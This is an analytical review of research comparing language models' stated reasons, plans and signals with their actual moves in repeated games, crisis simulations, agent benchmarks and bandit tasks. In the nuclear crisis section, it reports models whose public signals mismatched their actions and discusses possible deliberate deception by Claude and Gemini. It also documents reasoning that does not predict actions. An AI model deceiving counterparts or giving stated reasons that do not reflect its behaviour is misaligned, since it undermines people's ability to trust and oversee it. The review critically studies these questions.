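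Some of the model's reasons mentioned the short horizon but didn't take it into account. In one, the model noted the 75 percent chance that the game would end, then chose to cooperate because this "could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds". On average, only a third of a round would follow, so giving up 2 points now could protect about 0.67 points later. The move fits the written reason, so a test that only compared the two would have missed the error, which is that the reasoning quotes the probability without using it.

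Payne and Alloui-Cros took a random tenth of the stated reasons and had two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, label whether each one mentioned the remaining rounds or the chance of the game ending. The two models agreed on 84 percent of these labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.79 in the main text, but the appendix lists 0.75 for mentions of the horizon and 0.60 for whether the player modelled its opponent. Many of the reasons included the move, so the labelling wasn't blind to it. Versions of both labelling models had also played in some of the tournaments.

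The label records only whether a reason mentions the horizon, not whether it favours the long term, and the same ending rate can be given as a reason for either move. At the 25 percent rate, one Gemini reason includes the conclusion that "I should prioritize maximizing my points in the short term", while another describes defection as "a short-sighted move" because four more rounds were likely. If the models used the horizon correctly against opponents that reciprocate, they should cooperate more often when they mention it at ending rates of 10 and 25 percent, and less often at 75 percent.

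| Chance of ending | Model | Cooperation when the reason mentions the horizon | Cooperation when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gemini | 87.2% of 696 | 85.3% of 381 |
| 10% | OpenAI | 92.9% of 380 | 87.1% of 272 |
| 25% | Gemini | 62.5% of 120 | 81.6% of 98 |
| 25% | OpenAI | 81.8% of 55 | 78.4% of 74 |
| 75% | Gemini | 0.7% of 146 | 0% of 2 |
| 75% | OpenAI | 100% of 3 | 100% of 7 |
| 10%, random player added each phase | Gemini | 93.4% of 213 | 13.6% of 22 |
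| 10%, random player added each phase | OpenAI | 89.2% of 120 | 72.9% of 59 |

At the 10 percent rate, both differences are in the expected direction but small. Treating the reasons as independent gives z values of about 0.9 for Gemini and 2.5 for OpenAI, and both would be smaller if the analysis accounted for reasons that came from the same match.

At the 25 percent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 19 percentage points less often when it mentioned the horizon (z of about −3.1), the opposite of the expected direction. It may have treated that chance of ending as a reason to grab points. The gap could also come from pooling two separate tournaments, one with older models and one with newer ones. The table's 347 coded reasons at this rate are roughly a tenth of the 3,529 moves in the two tournaments. The older Gemini cooperated 47.3 percent of the time and the newer one 76.8 percent. If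 the older one also mentioned the horizon more often, combining them would produce a gap even if mentioning it made no difference to either.

The 75 percent rows can't show whether citing the horizon mattered. Gemini cited it in all but two of 148 reasons, which leaves too few reasons without it for a comparison. OpenAI's model, GPT-4o mini, has only ten coded reasons. Three cited the horizon, and all three came with cooperative moves, which is compatible with an underlying cooperation rate as low as 29 percent. The full record of moves establishes that GPT-4o mini cooperated in this tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros also say that it paid less attention to time as the horizon shrank, with mentions falling from 58 to 43 to 30 percent. The last figure is based on three reasons out of ten, with an interval from about 11 to 60 percent.

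The largest gap in the table is for Gemini in the tournament that kept reintroducing a random player. Gemini cooperated in 93 percent of moves when it mentioned the horizon and in 14 percent when it did not. But the 14 percent is based on 22 reasons, and some may come from matches already stuck in mutual defection, where the model had only the opponent's behaviour to write about.

The overall share of reasons that mention the horizon is also unclear. Payne and Alloui-Cros report 94 percent for Gemini and 76 percent for OpenAI in one place, but the counts above work out to about 70 and 58 percent.

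### Does the reason produce the move?

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasons are "instrumental", meaning that the model reaches its decision by writing them. They argue that justifications produced after the fact would not vary so systematically with the model's moves. But the two would also vary together if both depended on the state of the game. When an opponent defects, a model may retaliate and also write about the defection, whether or not the writing contributed to the retaliation.

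On an opening move, a model has no history from which to infer the opponent's strategy. When each round has a 75 percent chance of being the last, the average match lasts 1.33 rounds, so about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. Gemini's reasons contained no model of the opponent in 103 of 147 coded cases (70 percent). Payne and Alloui-Cros read this as strategic thinking, since an opponent matters less when there is little time left. But having so few earlier moves to analyse would produce much the same figure. If OpenAI's models usually opened by cooperating, the lack of history could also explain why they cooperated in all 105 coded cases in which they did not model the opponent.

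Looking only at moves that follow an opponent's defection removes part of this problem. After a defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2 percent of the time when the stated reason modelled the opponent and never when it did not, although the second group contained only about 23 reasons. Gemini retaliated 96.6 percent of the time with such modelling and 84.9 percent without it. This comparison holds the opponent's last move constant, but the rest of the match may differ, and a model already inclined to forgive may have less to say about the opponent.

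Mistakes are more informative, because mistaken reasoning can support a different move than the facts do. In the 75 percent tournament, Gemini once calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, instead of 1.33. It then cooperated, which would have been right for a four-round match. In another case, an OpenAI model cooperated again after writing that both players had cooperated throughout, although the opponent had just defected. Both moves fit the false statements better than the facts, as we would expect if the reasoning affects the moves.

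Two examples can't establish a pattern, however. GPT-4o mini cooperated after being exploited 15.5 to 47.3 percent of the time, depending on the tournament, so a false memory isn't needed to explain an act of forgiveness. A fuller test would collect every factual error in the 31,949 reasons and count how often the move fits the error and how often it fits the facts. A researcher could also correct the "four rounds" to 1.33 and let the model continue from there. Das and Dube changed a model's reasoning and measured its internal state in this same game, in experiments that a later section covers.

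Payne and Alloui-Cros also point out that the model writes the reason and the move as one continuous text, so "thinking" and "writing" are not separate activities. The reason comes before the move and could influence it, but the order doesn't prove that it did. They ran each tournament only once, so the study can't show how much the differences between conditions would vary if the same models played again.

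### Newer models in the same game

All the models in both studies are now old, and later work shows that the OpenAI model's cooperativeness and Gemini's ruthlessness in the 2025 tournaments were specific to those versions. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the cooperation games, GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the newer GPT-5 Nano and 48.4 percent for the larger GPT-5.4. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

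The models in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma knew the game would last ten rounds. A model that cooperates only for the sake of later rounds should therefore defect in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 percent of first rounds and more than 54 percent of the time in every round through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Its vocabulary also changed in the tenth round, from "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". Part of that change is trivial, because a model that is about to defect will probably use the word. The loss of "trust" and "reputation" is more informative, because those reasons no longer applied.

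Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 56 percent of tenth rounds, citing fairness and mutual benefit. Fairness can justify cooperating in the last round because it doesn't depend on another one. Their moves would not have matched their reasons if they had said they were protecting future gains. Affonso adds that the models may not have applied the end-of-game logic to the decision. The evidence is also limited for the most capable models, because they played each combination of game and opponent only once.

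*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repeat of the test with changing ending rates, but it has no written reasons because the models were told to give only their move. It used the same payoffs and ending rates of 1, 10, 20 and 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations as the rate rose, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B didn't change. The test can't show whether these last two ignored the ending rate or correctly calculated that they had no need to change, because even at the highest rate, where d (the chance of another round) is 0.5, cooperating against grim trigger does as well as defecting.

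Other work suggests that the chance of another round often has no effect on how models play repeated games. *CoopEval* (2026), whose models include GPT-5.2, also found that it didn't affect cooperation. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites earlier experiments with the same result for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model says it is cooperating because the game will probably continue, but cooperates just as often when the game will probably end, its stated reason fails the counterfactual test.

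*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had seven openly available models play four games that pit individual gain against joint gain, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92.1 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the last two rounds and in 20.6 percent when it could see 80. The study also counted words in the models' reasoning, comparing forward-looking terms with terms about past moves and avoiding risk. With 80 rounds visible, the forward-looking ratio averaged 0.504 in the combinations that stayed cooperative and 0.340 in the others.

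Liu and colleagues then trained one of the affected models, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a single game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by between 14.7 and 79.3 percentage points in all four games, including three that were absent from the training. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's reasoning and its moves changed too. They selected the examples for their reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98 percent ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate from the moves in the examples rather than from the reasoning. Training another copy on forward-looking reasoning that ends in defection would help to show which was responsible.

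When Liu and colleagues had the models play without writing out their reasoning, cooperation often fell less as the history grew. In those cases, writing out the reasoning evidently made the models less cooperative, even though they were instructed to aim for long-term rewards.

### Crisis simulations and the language of stability

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared reasons with actions in a less abstract setting. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, took part in four simulations originally run with students on US graduate courses. Three were about the Arctic, the Middle East and tensions between the US, China and Taiwan, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. For each country or organisation, the model chose economic, security and political actions from a fixed list and explained each choice. Each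 action had a severity rating on a six-level scale, and GPT-4o labelled the main argument in each explanation.

All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. This seems at first to contradict their explanations, in which the most common argument was strategic stability and de-escalation (between 34 and 38 percent of main arguments).

The data don't establish that reading. GPT-4o's definition of the stability category included deterrence and sending signals to adversaries, and a severe action can serve either purpose. Solopova and colleagues also didn't report whether the explanations that cited stability accompanied the severe actions. The human participants escalated between rounds too. The wildfire simulation had only one round, so its decisions appear only in the first-round figures. If disaster relief involved milder actions than a dispute over Taiwan,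 the absence of those decisions from the second round would be enough to make severity appear to rise.

The answer format limits what can be learned from the explanations. The models had to give each action's title before explaining it, so the written explanation could not have influenced the choice. They also gave their decisions for both rounds in a single reply, so their second-round choices continued a plan without any news of how the first round had gone. The students, by contrast, discussed the first round's results before choosing again. In a nuclear crisis game by Payne, models signal their intentions before they act, which allows a more direct comparison of stated intentions and actions.

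## Declared plans and intentions compared with what the agent does next

An agent's declared plan or intention is easier to check than a broad reason such as "sustainable growth". If the agent writes "take the mug, clean it, put it in the coffee machine" before acting, we can compare its next actions with those steps and their order.

An agent that declares a plan before acting can't tailor the plan to a move it has already made. Even if its next action matches the plan, that doesn't prove the plan caused the action. A mismatch is more informative because it shows that the agent didn't follow the plan, though it may have had a good reason.

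### Plans that agents wrote for themselves

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks were household chores in a home described in text (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). Each model chose a type of plan, wrote out the steps and then worked through the task in a ReAct loop. The agent could read its plan in the context but was not forced to follow it.

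A program then compared the declared steps with the agent's actions. It ignored steps that called for no action and allowed extra actions in between, but it counted a plan as preserved only if it could match every remaining step in the declared order. In one ALFWorld run, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It visited one countertop, found the mug on another, and then carried out the rest as planned. The program allowed the extra visit and matched all six steps.

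Most plans outside WebArena failed this test.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The range of 22 to 45 percent in the paper's abstract leaves out WebArena and Gemma's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench. The figures above come from the paper's results table, which contradicts the rates of 65.6 to 69.1 percent in the paper's discussion of WebArena.

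Models were less likely to preserve longer plans. On ALFWorld, the three models preserved 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. On WebArena, the rates were 59 to 69 percent for plans with four or five steps and 18 to 52 percent for those with eight to ten.

Part of this decline is expected, because one missed step fails the whole plan and longer plans have more steps to miss. An agent with a constant 80 percent chance of carrying out each step will complete a five-step plan 33 percent of the time and a seven-step plan 21 percent of the time. DeepSeek's ALFWorld rates are similar, at 36.7 percent for plans of four or five steps and 21.4 percent for six or seven. Gemma's rate fell from 49.6 to 4.8 percent, a much steeper drop than a constant chance per step would produce. Its longer plans may have been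 for harder tasks, or Gemma may have lost track of the longer plans.

A failed match is also weaker evidence of a broken plan than it may seem. Each run was limited to 24 actions in the environment, so an agent could fail by running out of actions. In every round of testing, DeepSeek also chose a type of plan called Sequential for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. Under the instructions, an agent with a Sequential plan may revise the remaining steps after seeing each result, but the program still compared its actions with the original steps. An agent that revised its plan as allowed could therefore count as having broken it.

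People find this hard to judge too. Two annotators read 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed in 71 cases on whether the agent had kept to its plan, a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35. The program agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. The rates in the table are best read as rough estimates.

### What happens when software enforces the plan

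Oota and colleagues also built software that itself controls the order of work, with a separate version for each type of plan. In a Predefined plan, the steps are fixed at the start. A Sequential plan can be revised after every step. A Hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. In Search, the model writes up to four competing plans, and the software tries each from a fresh start. A model acting as judge then picks the most promising attempt without seeing whether it succeeded.

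These are the shares of ALFWorld tasks that each model completed:

| How the agent worked | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Declared plan, not enforced | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Predefined, enforced | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Sequential, enforced | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| The type the model chose, enforced | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Hierarchical, enforced | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
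| Search, enforced | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper's most prominent result is the rise in DeepSeek's score from 0.48 to 0.92 with Search on every task. Sticking to a plan may not explain the whole gain, because Search also gives the agent about three complete attempts per task. When Oota and colleagues let DeepSeek try each task three times without a plan and had the same judge pick one attempt, it scored 0.53, so extra attempts account for some of the gain but not most of it.

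The Predefined version comes closest to testing fidelity alone, because the software holds the agent to a fixed list and does little else. It helped Gemma greatly, but improved DeepSeek's results by only about 8 percentage points and Qwen's by 1. For DeepSeek and Qwen, most of the improvement came from features added in the other versions, such as revising the plan, dividing up the work or trying several routes.

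On SWE-bench, the agent could also succeed without completing its plan. DeepSeek did best with Hierarchical plans, solving 44 percent of the tasks compared with 36 percent when nothing enforced the plan. In the one round for which Oota and colleagues report completion, it finished only about 2 of the 14 units in an average Hierarchical plan and completed the whole plan in 0.5 percent of tasks, so plan completion doesn't explain why these plans helped.

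Plans that looked good didn't succeed much more often either. On ALFWorld, a model's ratings of plan quality had a correlation of at most 0.18 with success on the task, so a convincing plan, like a convincing reason, may be a poor predictor of what the agent does next.

### When departing from a plan is sensible

An agent makes its plan before it knows what it will find, so departing from the plan can be justified. In another ALFWorld run, the plan listed two places to look for a tomato, the fridge and the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then sensibly moved on and took the tomato from the countertop. But after that it appeared to lose direction. It heated the tomato in the microwave, took it out and heated it again, and its listed actions never include the planned trip to the garbage can.

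Evidence is mixed on whether agents should be free to revise their plans. On ALFWorld, all three models did better with plans they could revise than with fixed ones. On SWE-bench, Qwen solved 30 percent of tasks with a fixed plan and 24 percent with a revisable one, and Gemma showed a similar gap.

Whether following a plan helps depends on the quality of the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent under eight variations of a plan that the researchers supplied. The standard plan helped the agent resolve more software problems, and periodic reminders reduced violations and improved success. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. An agent that ignores a bad plan may therefore serve its user better, even though it scores badly on compliance.

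Suppose an agent running a business declares that it will keep its cash until turn 10, then buys a machine at turn 5. The purchase may serve the same long-term goal better than waiting if the price has just halved, but it is much harder to defend if nothing has changed since the declaration. A researcher can prepare for this by having the agent state its exceptions in advance, for example "keep the cash until turn 10 unless the machine costs less than 50". Buying the machine early would then clearly break the plan only if it cost 50 or more.

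If an agent can rewrite its plan at any time, each new plan may record only what the agent is about to do. In that case, perfect compliance doesn't show whether the agent follows longer-term plans. With enforced Sequential plans on ALFWorld, all three models completed 100 percent of their declared steps but failed at least a third of the tasks. It makes sense to keep the original plan as well and to examine what prompted each revision.

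### Public signals in a nuclear crisis

A declaration can also be a message to a rival, which gives the agent a reason to break it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Every turn, each model privately assessed the situation, itself and its opponent, and forecast the opponent's next move. It then publicly announced what it intended to do, and privately chose an action and wrote a rationale. The two players moved simultaneously.

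The models chose among 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned each option a value between −95 and 1000, but the models saw only written descriptions. An action matched its signal if their values were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Matched the signal | Action more severe | Action less severe | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | +27 |
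| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | −8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | +14 |

With a few hundred decisions per model, the difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but Gemini's rate is more clearly lower. When Claude and GPT-5.2 departed from their announced plans, Claude tended to go further than planned and GPT-5.2 tended to do less.

Payne found that Claude's signals matched 84 percent of its actions valued below 200 on the severity scale, but only 27 percent of those between 200 and 500 and 40 percent of those above 500. In the two upper groups, nearly all the actions that didn't match were more severe than the signal. Payne concludes that Claude built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it once they were high.

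The scoring itself produces some of this pattern, because the options are close together at the bottom of the scale and far apart at the top. A model that announced limited sanctions (20) and then ordered artillery exchanges and air strikes (60) would still get a match, but one that announced it would move nuclear weapons forward (175) and then carried out a nuclear test (250), the next option up, would not. Between 200 and 500, only an exact match counts.

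Sorting the turns by action adds to the effect. A turn goes into the low group if the model threatens something drastic but does something mild, and into the high group if it announces something mild but does something drastic. So the high group will tend to contain actions that exceeded their signals, even if the model's signals are merely unreliable rather than deceptive. Claude may well have been deceptive, but these percentages are not enough to show it.

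### How deception confuses the comparison

An agent that misleads its rival with a public signal may still act on its private reasons. If it privately reasons that it should launch a surprise attack and then attacks, its action matches its reasoning even though its signal was false. Payne's match rates measure only how often actions matched public signals, so Gemini's rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half its decisions contradicted its reasoning.

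In turn 40 of one game, for example, Claude signalled that it would deploy nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened to destroy major cities (850). In its private rationale, it described its territorial and conventional military position as "catastrophic" and argued that accepting the losses would encourage challenges elsewhere. The action was 675 points above the signal but consistent with the private reasoning.

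The false signal may not even have been deception. According to one of the paper's appendices, a player learns its rival's signal only on the following turn. Turn 40 was the last possible turn, so under that rule the signal could not have misled anyone, and Claude may have treated signals as a formality by then. But another appendix describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn, which would make deception possible.

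A model's private claim to be deceptive also needs checking. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". If that is true, the mismatches between its signals and its actions were deliberate. But a model can say this about any erratic sequence of moves, so the claim explains little unless it can be used to predict when the signals will be false. The wording also has an obvious source. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado", so Gemini may have been acting out its assigned character.

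To test whether an agent acts on the long-term reasons it cites, it is best to compare its actions with its private rationale, since rivals don't see the rationale and the agent can't use it to mislead them. A researcher could hide the actions and have coders predict each one, first from the rationale alone and then from the public signal alone. If coders can predict the action from the rationale but not from the signal, deception is a plausible explanation. If they can't predict it from either, the agent's reasoning doesn't account for its behaviour.

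Conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") are harder to score. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 that Payne counted. In one, it promised "appropriate measures" if its opponent, Claude, used nuclear weapons. Claude used one that same turn, while GPT-5.2 only announced that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne calls the threat hollow, but "appropriate measures" is vague enough to cover almost any response. Claude's stated limit was easier to test. It argued for threatening a strategic nuclear attack without carrying one out, and it never chose all-out nuclear war in 14 games.

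### Weaknesses that the models named and repeated

Some of the private assessments look like evidence of a knowing-doing gap. In turn 7 of a game with no deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms". In turn 10 of a game against Claude, it wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness" but remained restrained. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn.

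These remarks are less spontaneous than they appear, because the game requires each model to assess its own abilities every turn, and a model that has to discuss its weaknesses will usually name some. Even if the self-criticism is accurate, it may have no connection to how the model chooses its move.

GPT-5.2 also had a stated reason for its restraint, since its declared objective in several games was to recover territory or preserve its alliances while avoiding nuclear escalation. Holding back did not win territory, but it served the aim of avoiding escalation. Payne suggests that training on human preferences made the model reluctant to escalate, but acknowledges that outsiders can't prove this. Whatever the cause, this reluctance was part of the model's declared objective, so it was not a hidden motive.

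GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when the scenario had no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. With a deadline, its average action rose from 78 to 200. On the final turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Its stated reason correctly accounted for the deadline, since a player with no turns left gains nothing by waiting.

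The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the open-ended ones in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the deadline. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that "all options must be considered". A proper counterfactual test would add a deadline to one of the open-ended scenarios and change nothing else.

### An extreme outcome with no mismatch

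In turn 19 of a game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 was losing territory to Gemini. It reasoned privately that this turn had to set up the last one, and that failing to answer an expected nuclear attack would leave it open to coercion. It signalled an expanded nuclear campaign, valued at 725, and chose that same action. It described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the turn ended in all-out nuclear war, valued at 1000.

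The jump came from a rule that simulates accidents. Whenever a player chooses an option valued at 125 or more, the software may replace it with one that is one to three steps more severe. The probability of a replacement is 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. From 725, the next three options are 850, 950 and 1000, so GPT-5.2's jump to 1000 was the largest possible. If all three jumps are equally likely, the chance of this result was between about 1.7 and 5 percent.

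The model's decision was extreme and many people would find it appalling, but it matched the model's signal exactly and was consistent with its private reasoning. The outcome differed from the signal by 275 points, so an observer who compared those two might conclude that the model had lied about a limited strike.

Payne's paper is inconsistent about turn 19. The main discussion and an appendix say that GPT-5.2 chose 725 and that an accident raised it, while three footnotes say that it chose 1000. A summary of the game also lists the action as 1000 and presents it as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. GPT-5.2 had shown restraint on the previous turn, when it signalled 350 and chose only 80. But the rationale that Payne quotes for turn 19 is about territory and the approaching deadline, and doesn't mention setting a trap.

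Accidents could affect the wider statistics too. They occurred in 46 of roughly 658 moves, or about 7 percent. If the match rates use the resulting actions instead of the chosen ones, some of the recorded mismatches are accidents. Opponents also had difficulty telling accidents from deliberate escalations, because they saw only the more severe action and no model ever told its rival that an escalation was unintended.

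### Stated values and the advice that follows

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared what models declared with what they did in a setting without rivals or chance events. They wrote 4,941 requests for personal advice. Models first said which of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, their advice should encourage or discourage. They then answered each request twice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. Another model labelled the values each answer promoted.

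Rakshit and colleagues scored the agreement from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to encouragement, discouragement and neutrality. Random labels would score about 0.3.

| Model | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Writing out the reasoning lowered the agreement for three of the models and raised it slightly for Gemini. Rakshit and colleagues use the term pseudo-deliberation for reasoning that appears principled but does not make behaviour more consistent with the stated values. GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned values such as power, stimulation and achievement that were then missing from its advice.

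However, leaving a value out is different from acting against it. A short answer can't promote ten values at once, and the scoring counts any value the answer doesn't mention as neutral. A model that says advice should encourage achievement, then recommends a doctor's appointment without discussing achievement, loses points even though the advice doesn't conflict with its stated view. A model may also notice a consideration while reasoning and sensibly decide that it doesn't matter in this case.

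Rakshit and colleagues then tried to close the gap with GPT-4o. Two rounds of correcting the final answer raised the answer's score from 0.451 to 0.577, while two rounds of correcting the reasoning raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444. The comparison favours correcting the answer, because only the answer is scored and the same labelling system guided the corrections. Human readers showed a smaller difference between the two methods. Excluding ties, they preferred corrected answers to the originals in 65 to 68 percent of comparisons, and answers based on corrected reasoning in 57 to 60 percent.

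The result is evidence about the step from reasoning to stated conclusion, where a model can raise a consideration and then drop it. It is weaker evidence about long-term behaviour, because each exchange ends when the model gives its advice, and the model never has to act on the consequences.

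## Tasks in which the right action can be calculated

An agent that departs from its own plan or reasons may have made a mistake, or it may have noticed something the plan or reasons left out. Researchers can tell these cases apart more easily in a task where a formula gives the right action, called the reference action. They can compare the reference action with the agent's reasoning and then with the action it took.

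| | Action matches the reference | Action differs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning points to the reference | Sound reasoning, followed | Knowing-doing gap |
| Reasoning points elsewhere | Luck, or some other route to the right action | Bad reasoning |

The two cases on the right can produce the same poor results but need different remedies. Better information or a calculator may help a model that reasons badly, but will do little for one that already works out the right answer and then does something else.

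### Choosing among options with unknown payoffs

In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option gives a random reward around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. This is about the simplest task in which short-term and long-term gains conflict. Trying an unfamiliar option may mean a smaller reward now, but if the agent finds a better option, it can choose it on every remaining turn. Researchers measure performance by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option.

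A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. At every turn, it chooses the option with the highest score:

score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of choices made so far and n is the number of times the agent has chosen that option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent tries the option more often and grows slowly while the agent chooses other options. An untried option has an infinite bonus, so the agent tries every option once before repeating any.

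Suppose an agent has made ten choices between two options.

| Option | Times chosen | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 2.02 |

A greedy chooser picks A because 0.60 is higher than 0.50, while UCB picks B because two tries are too few to estimate B's average reliably. If B keeps averaging 0.50, UCB chooses it five times in a row and then returns to A. But if B's true average is 0.90, a greedy chooser may never discover this, and staying with A for the remaining 40 turns would earn it about 12 fewer points.

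### The buttons that Gemma 2 never pressed

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave this task to Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model, with coloured buttons as the options. They told the model to write out the UCB rule, calculate a score for each button and choose accordingly. It played 64 runs of 50 turns each. They counted a rationale as correct if it gave the highest score to the correct button, even if the numbers were slightly off.

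The model's rationales were correct 87 percent of the time. But the paper reports that when its rationale was correct, the model took the greedy action in 58 percent of cases and the optimal one in only 21 percent.

The paper's figures vary, with 64 percent for greedy actions in its introduction and 89 percent for correct rationales in an appendix. The 58 and 21 percent also appear to be shares of all decisions, since the figures for correct rationales add up to 87 percent, not 100. If so, the model took the greedy action after about 67 percent of its correct rationales and the optimal action after about 24 percent. On either reading, it took the greedy action more often than the optimal one after a correct rationale.

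In this test, the greedy action is the button with the highest UCB score among those already tried. If that button also has the highest score overall, the choice counts as optimal. The greedy and optimal actions can differ only while at least one button is untried, so every "greedy" choice in the results means the model pressed a button it had already tried while another was still untried. In the two-option example, choosing A would count as "other" rather than "greedy", because the agent had tried both options and B had the higher score.

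Because an untried button has an infinite score, the "greedy" failure is narrower than the word suggests, and the count of greedy choices is inflated. If the model never presses the yellow button, yellow keeps its infinite score until the run ends, and that one omission can be counted as a greedy choice on dozens of turns. The infinite score also makes the rationales easier to get right, because while any button is untried, the model only needs to know that untried buttons come first, whatever scores it calculates for the others.

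A response that Schmied and colleagues print in full shows both points. The model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and no other button. It calculated scores of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, although its own formula gives about 1.6 for both. It correctly gave the untried buttons a score of infinity, with the note "We'll explore these later". It then said that green had the highest score and chose it. It acknowledged that the rule gives priority to untried buttons, but called green's score "high enough to warrant another try".

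The model's stated decision was therefore already wrong before it acted. The decision contradicted the scores a few lines above, and the model then followed it. The note about exploring later also resembles the long-term reasons in earlier sections, since it postpones exploration that the rule requires immediately.

Other experiments in the paper support this diagnosis. Without the instruction to follow UCB, the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 had tried only about 65 percent of the buttons after 50 turns when there were ten buttons. With 20 buttons, the largest models had tried 45 percent. When the software made the agent press every button once at the start, the 27B model's regret came close to UCB's, so the model could use information about the buttons but often didn't collect it on its own.

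Besides greed, repetition in the model's history also led to poor choices. Schmied and colleagues filled the history with up to 100 repetitions of a single action. The 2B model mostly copied that action, even when the history showed a better one. The 27B model largely avoided this. An agent that makes the same choice every turn may therefore be continuing a pattern in its context, whatever reason it writes each time.

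### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, in this case both the rationale it wrote and the button it chose. This lowered regret for the 2B and 9B models. The 2B model also explored more, and the share of the ten buttons it tried rose by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers added a bonus of one point for pressing an untried button, the share of buttons tried rose from about 50 to 70 percent.

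The written rationales seem to have been important, since without them the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained version that wrote out its reasoning. The paper's claim that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap is less well supported. The paper measures how often correct rationales are followed by wrong actions in the 27B model, but its training results are for the two smaller models. Those results show better exploration and lower regret, which a narrower gap would help to explain, but they don't include measurements of the gap before and after training.

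*PaperGuide* (2026) uses a similar test, with three options, to compare Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, with an agent of the same size designed to read research papers. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly on only 13.7 percent of turns and chose the right option on 41.6 percent of those. The agent reasoned correctly on 16.5 percent of turns and chose the right option on 50.3 percent of those. Random choice would be right a third of the time, so even correct reasoning had a modest effect on these small models' choices. Their main problem was the reasoning itself, which was wrong on more than four turns in five.

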